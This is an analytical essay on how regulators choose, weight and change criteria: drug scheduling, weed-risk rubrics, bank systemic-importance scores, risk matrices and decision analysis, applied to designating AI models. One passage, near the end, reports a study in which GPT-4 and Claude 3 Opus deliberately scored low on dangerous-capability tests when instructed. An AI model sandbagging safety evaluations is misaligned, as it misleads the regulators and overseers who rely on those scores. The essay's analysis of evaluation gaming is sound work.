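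Critics can point out that the president asked for a review of a single drug and the department then wrote a test that this drug passed. The first part of the test fits marijuana closely, because no other Schedule I drug had state medical programmes on a comparable scale. The Justice Department also removed an obstacle. In 1972 it had concluded that an international treaty required marijuana to be in Schedule I or II, but in a 2024 opinion it decided that Schedule III plus extra regulations would do, though it called the question "a close one". The April 2026 order then moved medical products to Schedule III by a route that required no test, so a critic could reasonably suspect that the government chose the outcome first.

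A close fit between a test and one drug is ambiguous evidence that the test was chosen to reach a wanted answer. If "accepted" means accepted by doctors and their regulators, a correct test should pick out the one Schedule I drug that so many of them accept. The case for widening DEA's test seems strong. The reason for setting the scientific requirement at "some credible" support is less clear. The Justice Department found only that this amount was sufficient, and it acknowledged that the statute allowed more than one way to decide. Whoever set the requirement knew how much evidence marijuana had, so that choice deserves more suspicion than the decision to consider doctors' experience.

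Why an official changed a test is a separate question from whether the new test is better. An official who wants a particular result may still find a real error in the old test, and one with no preference may write a bad replacement. Both questions apply to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework under criteria it published in the same document.

### Three places to move the answer

The marijuana case involved changes of three kinds, and they differ in how easily outsiders can detect them.

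*Changing the test* means replacing the criteria or the combination rule, as in the switch from five parts to two. It is the most visible kind because lawyers can compare the two texts. The switch led to a written objection from DEA, a 2024 legal opinion and a hearing.

*Changing the weights* means keeping the same criteria but giving some of them more or less importance. In 2016 the health department considered the eight factors and concluded that marijuana had a high potential for abuse. In 2023 it considered the same factors and judged the potential lower than that of drugs in Schedules I and II. New data may explain much of the change, but the department stated no weights in either year, so nobody can separate the effect of the data from a change in how it weighed, for example, the number of users against the harm to each one. Experts have scored the harms of drugs with explicit weights,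 as a later section describes, but the statute does not require them.

*Changing what counts as evidence* can alter a rating even if the criteria and their weights stay the same. When the health department compared hospital stays linked to three drugs, alcohol accounted for the most, marijuana for about half as many, and cocaine for about half as many as marijuana. Per 100,000 users, the order reversed, with 7,000 to 8,000 stays for cocaine, about 2,000 for marijuana and about 1,000 for alcohol. An official could defend using either totals, which better measure the burden on hospitals, or rates, which better measure the danger to each user, because the statute refers only to "risk" to "the public health".

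Excluding evidence has a similar effect. DEA's lawyers dismissed a doctor's testimony about the dangers of marijuana to adolescents as irrelevant, even though the health department had considered the risks to young people under the sixth factor. The lawyers had a better reason to dismiss witnesses who objected to legalisation, which nobody had proposed at the hearing.

AI evaluations offer many opportunities for this third kind of change. OpenAI chose the cautious method for scoring GPT-6 Astra's refusals in its biology tests and disclosed it. A company that chose a less cautious method and didn't disclose it could report a lower count under the same criteria and thresholds, and few readers would think to ask how it had scored the refusals.

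### Committing in advance

A regulator that wants to prevent all of this would need to fix and publish the criteria, the weights or combination rule, the cut-off, and the rules for turning evidence into ratings, such as whether to use totals or rates and how to treat missing data. If it fixed the weights but left the ratings open to interpretation, people would mostly argue about the ratings instead.

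Medical researchers who test a treatment can measure many outcomes and then emphasise whichever one improved. Around 2000, researchers running American trials began to declare their main outcome in a public register before they started. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large publicly funded trials in heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, and afterwards only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments had to beat, so registration probably does not explain the whole drop. But choosing the outcome late may have made the earlier results look better, even though the researchers were careful and published their methods.

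Participants in the police chief experiment also did not know the applicant's gender when they committed to their criteria. Regulators rarely have that advantage. If the Commission published weights for Annex XIII tomorrow, its staff would already know which models are just below the compute threshold and who makes them. The Commission could reduce this problem by having people who have not seen the current files set the weights using invented models, and by checking the results on models from earlier years. An outside body could also set the weights, though it may have favourites too.

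Publishing reasons is an easier safeguard to adopt, but a weaker one. Trademark judges write out their reasons factor by factor, and in Beebe's data their findings on the minor factors still tended to match the verdict. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research and found that having to explain a decision makes people more self-critical mainly when they know about the requirement before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed to a view mostly produce better defences of it. A regulator should therefore write down its reasoning on each criterion before reaching a verdict, as in the mediating assessments protocol. Reasons written afterwards are still useful, because later readers can compare them across cases and notice when the same fact counts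 in opposite directions.

The strongest objection to fixing criteria in advance is that it can lock in mistakes. DEA published its five-part test in 1992 and applied it consistently for three decades. If the 2024 opinion is right, DEA was applying the wrong test throughout. Schedule I drugs also had difficulty meeting the test, because the controls on them make it harder to run the studies it required. When acting Attorney General Todd Blanche announced the April order, he said it would allow research on safety and efficacy. No Schedule I drug could meet some parts of the 1989 test, and it took a lawsuit to remove them.

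AI criteria would become outdated much faster. Some of OpenAI's biology tests became too easy within a few model generations, and a fixed compute threshold does not account for better algorithms. Companies can also adjust their behaviour to criteria they know, as banks have done with regulators' indicators.

As a compromise, a regulator could commit to a procedure for changing its criteria. It would normally try a new test on past cases first, apply it only from the next case onwards, and publish the current case's result under both the old and new tests. For marijuana, that would have meant announcing that the drug failed the five-part test, passed the two-part test, and would be rescheduled because the government now thought the five-part test was based on a misreading of the statute. People could then argue about that interpretation. The delay is harder to accept when the missing criterion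 concerns a serious danger, such as a model's harmful ability that nobody had thought to list. An emergency exception could cover such cases, provided that it expired unless the regulator adopted the new criterion for everyone.

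## Scoring rubrics and what they do to errors and incentives

With a scoring rubric, a regulator sets the questions, points and cut-off in advance, then adds up the points instead of making a final overall judgment. Psychologists have compared such sums with expert judgment since the 1950s, and the sums have usually done at least as well.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In *clinical* prediction, an expert studies the person's file and forms a judgment, while in *mechanical* prediction, a formula or table gives the answer, so everyone who applies it correctly gets the same result. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

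*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

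A 10% gain is modest, and some comparisons are less favourable. In the few studies that compared diagnostic rules with doctors' own judgment, the rules were rarely better. Often the two differed only in their threshold for calling a patient sick, so whichever missed fewer sick patients also cleared fewer healthy ones. But a formula that only matches human judgment still has advantages, because it costs little to use and always gives the same answer for the same file.

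Most of these formulas used weights that researchers had fitted to past outcomes. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how much the weights mattered. Dawes put the criteria on a common scale and gave each the same weight. The table shows how well different methods' predictions correlated with what happened, where 1 is perfect:

| What they predicted | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
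|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than people did in every comparison. They also beat the fitted weights in both student samples, which had only about 100 students each. The sample of 861 patients was large enough to fit the weights properly, and there the fitted weights beat equal weights.

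Dawes also tried predicting whether a couple was happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in one sample, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse. The rule was therefore right for 40 of 42 couples, though the sample was small.

### When equal weights are good enough

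Weights matter little when the criteria rise and fall together, because a case that does well under one set of weights will then do well under most others. Suppose there are n criteria on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r. The correlation between an equal-weight score and a score with weights wᵢ that add up to 1 is:

√[ (1/n + r(1 − 1/n)) / (Σwᵢ² + r(1 − Σwᵢ²)) ]

With the earlier weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the result depends heavily on r:

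| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.2 | 0.69 |

Across all AI models, compute, benchmark scores and popularity probably rise together, so the top row roughly describes a regulator's situation. But the models most likely to need a designation decision have uneven ratings, like models A and C in the earlier example, so the criteria may be negatively correlated among them. Equal weights are therefore least safe for these models, which are the ones the Commission would most want to use them on.

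Equal weighting also requires someone to choose relevant criteria and to know whether more of each is good or bad. More arguments are a bad sign for a couple, and a higher exam score is a good sign for an applicant. It is less clear whether openness makes an AI model more or less risky, since publishing the model's weights helps both attackers and the researchers who look for its flaws.

Dawes had the outcomes, namely the students' grades and the professors' ratings, so he could tell that equal weights worked. A regulator without outcomes can still add up equally weighted scores, but it can't find out whether the total predicts anything.

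Dawes does discuss using equal weights for one decision that had no such outcome, the choice of a bullet for Denver's police. The police wanted a bullet that would stop people more effectively, and critics feared that it would injure them more severely. The method was to score each candidate bullet on separate considerations and weight those equally. The weights express what the city cares about, so no later measurement could show them to be right or wrong. Designating an AI model is partly a prediction about harm and partly a choice of this kind, and the research on mechanical prediction supports rubrics only for the prediction.

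### Forty-nine questions about a plant

Australia has a rubric with good outcome data. Most of its weeds are foreign plants that people introduced on purpose, mainly for gardens and farms, according to Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009), in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*. Since 1997 the government has screened proposed imports with the Weed Risk Assessment. Paul Pheloung, Peter Williams and Stephan Halloy (1999) described it in *A Weed Risk Assessment Model for Use as a Biosecurity Tool Evaluating Plant Introductions*. It works like this:

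1. An assessor answers up to 49 questions about the plant's history, preferred climate, traits, reproduction and means of spreading. Most answers are yes, no or don't know. The assessor needs at least ten answers, spread across the main parts of the questionnaire.
2. Each answer has fixed points. Spines add 1 and living in water adds 5, while heavy domestication takes off 3. A record as a weed in other countries counts for more if the plant suits Australia's climate.
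3. The assessor adds up the points. The total can range from −14 to 29.
4. A total of 0 or less means accept, 1 to 6 means evaluate further, and 7 or more means reject.

An invented garden shrub might score as follows, if its other answers add nothing:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Has it gone wild outside its native range? | Yes | 2 |
| Is it an environmental weed elsewhere? | Yes | 4 |
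| Does it have spines, thorns or burrs? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it produce viable seed? | Yes | 1 |
| Do birds spread the seeds? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it regrow from fragments? | No | −1 |
| Does it have natural enemies in Australia? | Yes | −1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

The shrub is narrowly rejected. If it had never become an environmental weed anywhere, it would score 3 and go to further evaluation. The rule is compensatory, so having natural enemies can offset having spines, and no single trait leads to automatic rejection.

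The middle band is a sensible feature that a yes-or-no designation lacks. Clear cases can be decided by score with little effort, while people judge the doubtful ones. The rubric handles missing information less well. A "don't know" usually scores nothing, so a poorly studied plant may get a lower total than a well-studied one with the same traits. Requiring at least ten answers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

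#### How accurate it is

Pheloung and colleagues tested the rubric on 370 plants already in Australia, whose behaviour was known to experts. The rubric rejected every serious weed or sent it for further evaluation, and it rejected only 7% of the non-weeds.

Researchers have since tested the Australian Weed Risk Assessment in temperate and tropical places, on islands and continents. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon 2008) reports that, on average, the system correctly rejected 90% of major invaders and correctly accepted 70% of non-invaders. A short second screen for the doubtful plants cut the share still needing evaluation from 27% to 10%. New Zealand and Hawaii have adopted the system, according to EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean.

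In *Risk Assessment for Invasive Species Produces Net Bioeconomic Benefits* (2007), Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff estimated that the screening could save Australia $1.67 billion over 50 years, even after allowing for lost trade in harmless plants that the rubric wrongly keeps out. A rubric that makes many mistakes can therefore still be worth having if the mistakes it avoids cost much more.

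The averages combine tests that differed somewhat in method. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, which draws on a test in Florida, found that the tests varied in the share of weeds among the plants and in how much evidence an assessor needed to answer a question. Two assessors with the same 49 questions can therefore disagree if one accepts a gardener's report as evidence of spread and the other requires a scientific paper.

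A tougher objection is that these tests used plants with a known history. An assessor who knows that a plant has invaded Florida may find it easier to answer yes to questions about how it spreads. Several questions also directly concern weediness elsewhere, which is good evidence for a plant that has been introduced widely but is unavailable for one that has never grown outside its native range. Philip Hulme (2012), in *Weed Risk Assessment: A Way Forward or a Waste of Time?*, doubts that such scores predict invasions well enough to rely on. One reason, covered in a later section, is the number of false alarms when few of the imported plants would become weeds.

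The rubric also makes its mistakes harder to find. If Australia keeps a plant out, nobody learns whether it would have been harmless there. Accepted plants provide evidence, but slowly, since some species grow for decades before they spread. Even so, the rubric passed when people compared its results with several hundred known outcomes, and no list of AI criteria has been tested this way.

### A score for the world's largest banks

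Bank regulators had far less outcome data when they built their rubric. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that sets international standards, scores large banks by their importance to the global financial system. A bank with a high enough score is classed as a *global systemically important bank* (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital, so that its shareholders can absorb larger losses before it fails. US law, by contrast, gives regulators ten unweighted factors for designating other kinds of financial company.

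The score has 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20%, as the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) sets out. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000. The result is in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 1% of the sample's derivatives gets 100 points on that indicator. They then average the indicators within each category and average the five categories. (One category uses unequal weights inside it and has a cap, which doesn't affect this example.) An invented bank might look like this:

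| Category | What it includes | Bank's average share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 1.45% | 145 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | 1.60% | 160 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to, borrowing from and securities held by others | 1.20% | 120 |
| Substitutability | Custody, payments, underwriting and trading | 0.75% | 75 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets and traded securities | 1.60% | 160 |

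The five categories add up to 660 points, so the bank's score is 660 / 5 = 132, just over the cut-off of 130. This puts the bank in the lowest bucket, where it must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). If those come to €400 billion, the extra capital is €4 billion.

Grouping the indicators reduces the double counting that troubled Posner. Three overlapping measures of complexity share one category's 20%, so adding a fourth would not make complexity count for more. Grouping also gives the indicators unequal weights, because total exposures count for the full 20% while notional derivatives (the face value of contracts such as interest-rate swaps) count for a third of that.

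Supervisors can still place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025). Because they must depart from a published number to do so, their judgment is easier to spot than in a holistic decision.

Banks move between buckets as their scores change. On the 2025 list of 29 banks, Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down (Finadium, *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*). In the November 2026 assessment, BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2% and that of the Japanese bank MUFG fell to 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*).

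Nobody can test this score the way researchers tested the weed rubric, because very few giant banks fail. Credit Suisse was on the list when the Swiss authorities arranged its rescue in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was not, but American authorities treated its failure that month as a systemic risk. Two cases can't establish the right weights for 13 indicators. The equal category weights are a reasonable default, and a bank can't easily claim that the regulator chose them to catch it.

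### Smaller at the end of December

Most of the indicators are amounts on a single date, the end of the bank's financial year. The invented bank could exploit this by cutting its derivatives by a fifth in the last week of December and rebuilding its position in January, a practice regulators call *window dressing*. If the bank held 2.4% of the sample's derivatives, the cut would reduce its share to about 1.9% and its overall score from 132 to about 129, so it would escape designation.

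Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, and that they do so more when they have more to gain from a lower score or can adjust their balance sheets more easily. Research at the German central bank by Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, also points to window dressing.

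Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, though. Customers close positions before the holidays, and some taxes and levies depend on year-end balance sheets. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tried to isolate the scoring system's effect with a difference-in-differences method, which compares how two groups change so that influences common to both cancel out. They attribute about half of the year-end fall in notional over-the-counter derivatives (those that banks trade directly with each other and with clients) to the scoring system. That half amounts to 3% to 5% of total global activity each year.

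Industry groups dispute the evidence. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial trade associations, argue in their *Consultation response* that the Committee has not based its proposed changes on robust evidence, and the Financial Services Forum asks in *GSIB scores and window dressing* where the "smoking gun" is. Their doubts are fair for studies that only observe a December dip, since a dip alone doesn't show its cause. They are less persuasive against Naylor and colleagues, whose estimate already leaves half the dip to other causes, and against the finding that banks with more to gain shrink more.

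A bank that engages in window dressing by shrinking temporarily on the reporting date lowers its score without a lasting fall in risk. It also slightly raises the scores of banks that don't shrink, because each score is a share of a total. The temporary cuts can disrupt markets when clients find it harder to trade. A permanent reduction in derivatives would be different, since reducing a bank's importance is one thing the surcharge might reasonably achieve.

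#### Averages instead of a snapshot

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year, preferably of daily values, for the ten indicators that measure an amount on a single date. The other three, which include payments, already cover the whole year. With daily averaging, cutting derivatives by a fifth for one week would lower the invented bank's score by less than a tenth of a point.

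The proposal would improve accuracy but add paperwork. Daily figures are hard to produce for some assets, particularly those without a market price. The Committee therefore considered less frequent averages for difficult indicators, but warned that banks might then concentrate their window dressing on those. It also considered exempting smaller banks from daily averages, except those close to the 130-point cut-off, which have the strongest incentive to window-dress.

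The draft set a target of 1 January 2027 for the switch to averages, with a trial year in 2026. In January, the Basel Committee still generally asked for year-end data in its *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026). On 16 October the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing and a new consultation on the whole scoring method. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (2026) describes an increase in the reporting threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion, which would cut the number of banks that report without being in the main sample by 60%. American regulators announced their own update to the surcharge in March 2026, and *G-Sib capital surcharge* discusses how averaging would change banks' incentives there.

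The Committee first published its method in 2013, so banks had more than a decade to respond to the year-end date before it finalised a remedy. Regulators who publish a rubric should probably expect such window dressing and keep enough data to detect it. The Committee could study it because banks reported comparable figures several times a year, whereas a regulator with only one figure per bank would have seen nothing unusual.

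### Scores made of words

Many organisations use a much simpler rubric, the *risk matrix*. It is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, each rated in words such as "low", "medium" and "high". Each cell is coloured to show the verdict, usually green for acceptable, yellow for doubtful and red for unacceptable.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a grid can't do everything its users expect. Cox measures risk as likelihood times severity, and requires every risk in a red cell to be greater than every risk in a green one. If the lowest likelihood category starts at zero, even its most severe cell contains risks with almost no chance of happening, so their likelihood times severity is close to zero. That cell therefore can't be red if any other cell is green. Yet many organisations would colour "very unlikely but catastrophic"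 red, and people often place the worst AI risks there.

A grid can also reverse the order of risks. Take a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.375 (low) | 0.375 (low) | Low | 0.14 |
| Y | 0.70 (high) | 0.05 (low) | Medium | 0.035 |

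X is four times as large as Y but gets the lower rating. Cox shows that if likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, every risk that this matrix rates low is at least as large as every risk it rates medium, so picking priorities at random would work better than using the matrix. Likelihood often does fall as severity rises, since disasters are rarer than small accidents.

Risk matrices are also coarse. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Most of the other pairs share a rating or fall in cells whose ranges overlap.

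Logarithmic scales, which E. S. Levine recommends in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), fix some of these problems. Each step on such a scale multiplies the value by the same amount, such as ten. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths both mean ten expected deaths. On logarithmic scales the two lie on the same diagonal, so colouring the grid by diagonals puts them in the same class. The lowest likelihood category also has a lower limit above zero. This removes the difficulty with "very unlikely but catastrophic", but only if the assessors can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, which they often can't for new AI risks.

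Defenders can also say that a matrix is meant to start a discussion, and that Cox compares it with exact numbers its users don't have. Cox's proof does not show that people do better without a matrix, but it is a strong reason not to treat the colours as a measurement. The result also applies beyond two-way grids. A regulator who scored Annex XIII's criteria as 1, 2 or 3 and added up the scores would lose the differences within each category, and could rank a smaller danger above a larger one.

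### What an AI rubric would lack

The Commission could easily write a rubric for Annex XIII that assigns points to each criterion and sets a cut-off for the total. But there is no agreed list of past models that did or did not pose a systemic risk, so it has nothing comparable to the 370 plants to test the rubric on. Measuring a hit rate of about 90% to within ten percentage points would take around 35 models known to be dangerous, plus a separate group known to be safe.

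OpenAI's ratings can't substitute for outcome data, because they are judgments about danger. A rubric fitted to them would approximate the judgments of OpenAI's safety committee. That might have some value, since Dawes also found that a formula fitted to a person's past judgments tends to predict better than the person does, apparently because it applies the same weights every time. But the rubric would also repeat any mistake the committee made consistently.

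Safeguards make it hard to tell whether an AI risk rating was right, much as quarantine does for plants. If a company restricts a model it rates Critical for cybersecurity and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been that dangerous. AI tests also go out of date quickly, whereas the way a plant's seeds spread changes little over decades.

A regulator could partly avoid this problem by predicting something nearer than catastrophe. It could use a rubric based on cheap automated tests to try to predict whether specialists will get a working attack out of a model within two days, as OpenAI's specialists did with GPT-6 Astra. Each trial would add a known outcome, even when the model turned out to be harmless. The rubric could then have a middle band like Australia's, which would send doubtful models to the specialists so that they don't spend time on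 obvious cases. The rubric would predict ability better than harm, so the regulator would still have to decide how much ability to allow.

### Whether developers would adjust to it

Unlike plants, banks and AI companies can change their answers to a rubric. The best-documented example in AI is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the restricted A100's processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The A800 avoided the restriction because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits. A year later, the government dropped the data-speed limit and tightened its measure of processing performance.

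Nvidia did this openly and legally, and the slower connection did reduce what the chip could do. But the regulator wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and the A800 was still useful for that. Like the banks, Nvidia had found the easiest change that would alter the classification.

The evidence for AI models is less direct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. Developers could publish their best result and leave out the others. Under a risk rubric, companies would want low scores instead of high ones, but being free to choose which version to report would still help them.

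Lowering a score on purpose is also technically possible. In *AI Sandbagging*, Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on harmless tests. The experiment does not show that any developer has done this to avoid a safety threshold. OpenAI accepted the more burdensome answer when it rated Astra Critical.

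It would be hard to tell whether a developer stopped a training run just short of the EU's compute threshold to avoid regulation or simply to use less compute, because better algorithms let companies train equally capable models with less of it. Regulators could look for *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a line, which economists use to detect people adjusting their income to tax brackets. If many models used 9 × 10^24 operations and hardly any used 1.1 × 10^25, that would be suspicious, particularly if developers that don't sell in the EU showed no such gap. The test needs accurate compute figures for models below the threshold, which the duty to notify the Commission doesn't cover.

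## Decision analysis with explicit weights

A scoring rubric applies the same points to every case, but somebody has to choose the points. The Basel Committee gave each of its five categories a weight of 20%. *Decision analysis* sets weights more carefully, by asking the people responsible how much of one thing they would give up to get more of another. When there are several criteria, practitioners call it multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA).

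Most versions use the *additive value model*:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here V is the overall value of an option, vᵢ is its value on criterion i, usually from 0 to 100, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. This is an ordinary weighted average, to which decision analysis adds a procedure for finding each vᵢ and wᵢ.

To get the v's, the group gives 0 to the worst level of a criterion and 100 to the best, then decides what the levels in between are worth. The values follow a straight line if every step matters equally, but often some steps matter more than others. For example, a group of European drug assessors, discussed below, decided that going from one flare-up of a disease a year to two was worse than going from none to one.

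Adding scores across criteria is valid only if the value of a good result on one criterion doesn't depend on the results on the others, a condition called preference independence. This condition fails for dangers that require both a model with a certain skill and public access to that model, so adding points for the two would overrate the risk from a model that has the skill but isn't publicly available.

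### Weighing swings instead of names

Weights should reflect how much specific changes in each criterion matter. An official asked whether hacking skill matters more than the number of users will probably say yes, but that answer is useless for setting weights because it leaves out how much each one changes. Going from 40% to 41% of test attacks completed matters far less than going from a thousand users to fifty million.

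*Swing weighting* asks about the gaps:

1. Fix the bottom and top of the scale for each criterion.
2. Imagine a case that is at the bottom of every scale.
3. Pick the criterion on which a swing from bottom to top would make the most difference, and give that swing 100 points.
4. Give every other swing points by comparison, so that one that matters half as much gets 50.
5. Divide each number of points by the total to get the weights.
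6. Cross-check. If two swings have 30 and 20 points, they should together matter as much as a swing with 50. If they don't, revise the points.

In *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, Angelis and Phillips compare weights to the conversion between temperature scales, where 9 Fahrenheit degrees equal 5 Celsius degrees. A weight converts units on one scale into units on another, so it has to change when either scale changes.

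Suppose an official scores AI models by how worrying they are, using two criteria: the share of test attacks a model completes, from 0 to 50%, and its number of users, from 0 to 20 million. She finds going from the bottom to the top of each range equally worrying, so she gives each criterion a weight of 0.5. Model F completes 40% of the attacks and has 4 million users. Model G completes 20% and has 16 million users.

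Then a model with 80 million users appears, and she extends the scale to include it. If each extra million users worries her as much as the last, the swing on users is now four times as large. She should therefore give it 400 points and attacks 100, which makes the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

| Scale for users | Weight on attacks | Weight on users | Score for F | Score for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
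| 0–80 million, new weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 24 |
| 0–80 million, old weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 30 |

With the new weights, G stays 20% ahead of F, as it should, since neither the models nor her opinion has changed. If she keeps the old weights, F overtakes G. The cut-off also has to move, from 55 to 22, because every score on the longer scale is two-fifths of what it was.

Companies would learn very little from a regulator's published weights without the ranges those weights are based on. User numbers and test scores in AI quickly exceed the top of their scales, so it would make sense to start with scales long enough to cover the next few years of models.

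### Finding the weight at which the verdict flips

Few people feel sure that a weight should be 0.5 and not 0.4. A *sensitivity analysis* changes a weight and checks whether the result changes with it. Let v be a case's value on the criterion in question, and R its weighted average on all the others. If the criterion's weight moves to w and the others keep their proportions, the total is wv + (1 − w)R. It equals the cut-off T when

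w = (T − R) / (v − R)

On the 20-million scale, F has a value of 20 for users and 80 for attacks. With a cut-off of 55, its verdict changes when the weight on users is (55 − 80) / (20 − 80), or about 0.42. G has values of 80 and 40, so its verdict changes at (55 − 40) / (80 − 40), or about 0.38.

| Weight on users | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | Designate | Don't designate |
| 0.38 to 0.42 | Designate | Designate |
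| Above 0.42 | Don't designate | Designate |

Officials whose preferred weights run from 0.45 to 0.7 can stop arguing, because they all reach the same verdicts. If their weights run from 0.3 to 0.5, they have found a disagreement that matters. This is probably the most useful thing the method does for a committee, since members have to agree only on which side of 0.38 or 0.42 they stand. (Changing one weight at a time can miss flips that need several weights to move together, so careful analysts try that too.)

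### Twenty drugs on one scale

The best-known use of the method in a policy dispute is the ranking of drugs in *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010). At a one-day workshop, members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which the psychopharmacologist David Nutt had founded, scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria concerned harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven concerned harm to others, such as crime and damage to families.

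On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and 0 meant no harm. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* describes how the members set the weights by comparing the swings from 0 to 100 on different criteria. For example, they judged whether the crime linked to the worst drug for crime was a bigger harm than the environmental damage from the worst drug for the environment.

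| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

The criteria for harm to users had 46% of the total weight, and those for harm to others had 54%. Crack's score would equal alcohol's only if the weight on harm to users rose to nearly 70%. Someone who thinks the committee gave somewhat too much weight to harm to others would therefore still rank alcohol first.

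The result is more sensitive to who does the scoring. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* compared the ratings of 101 German addiction specialists with those of an earlier European panel. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73, but the Germans rated alcohol, nicotine and cannabis less harmful than the panel had, and crack and ecstasy more harmful. Drug users surveyed for *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* rated heroin, cocaine and amphetamines more harmful than alcohol. Some criteria, such as economic cost, also seem to depend on how many people take a drug, which would raise alcohol's score. A score for the danger to each user could be quite different.

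Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson objected in *Basing Drug Scheduling Decisions on Scientific Ranking of Harmfulness* (2011) that one harm score can't settle how the law should treat a drug, because lawmakers need to know what a ban would change. Some of the harm from heroin, such as theft by people who need money for it, arises partly because heroin is illegal and expensive, so its score partly measures the effects of existing policy. Alcohol's score of 72 doesn't imply that prohibition would do more good than harm. Nutt's reply, *Let Not the Best Be the Enemy of the Good* (2011), defended an imperfect but explicit ranking as better than the unsystematic judgments it would replace.

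The ranking can't determine what a penalty should be, so the objection seems right about choosing a policy. But the reply seems right that the ranking can help check one. If the law punishes possession of a drug that scores 9 more severely than possession of one that scores 55, the ranking gives people a reason to ask why.

A danger score for an AI model has the same limit, because it doesn't measure what designating the model would achieve. To assess that, an analyst would have to score the options "designate" and "don't designate" on their consequences, including the cost to the developer and the harm that the extra duties would prevent.

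### A lupus drug and a one-day meeting

Medicines regulators come closer to such a comparison because they judge a drug against the alternative of not having it. In early 2011, assessors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disagreed about the safety of belimumab, the first new drug for lupus in 56 years, though they all thought its benefits were modest. Angelis and Phillips describe the one-day meeting at which five experts built an additive model of two doses and a placebo.

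The experts chose nine effects. These four had 84% of the weight:

| Effect | Weight | 10 mg | 1 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flare-ups per patient each year | 39.1 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.51 |
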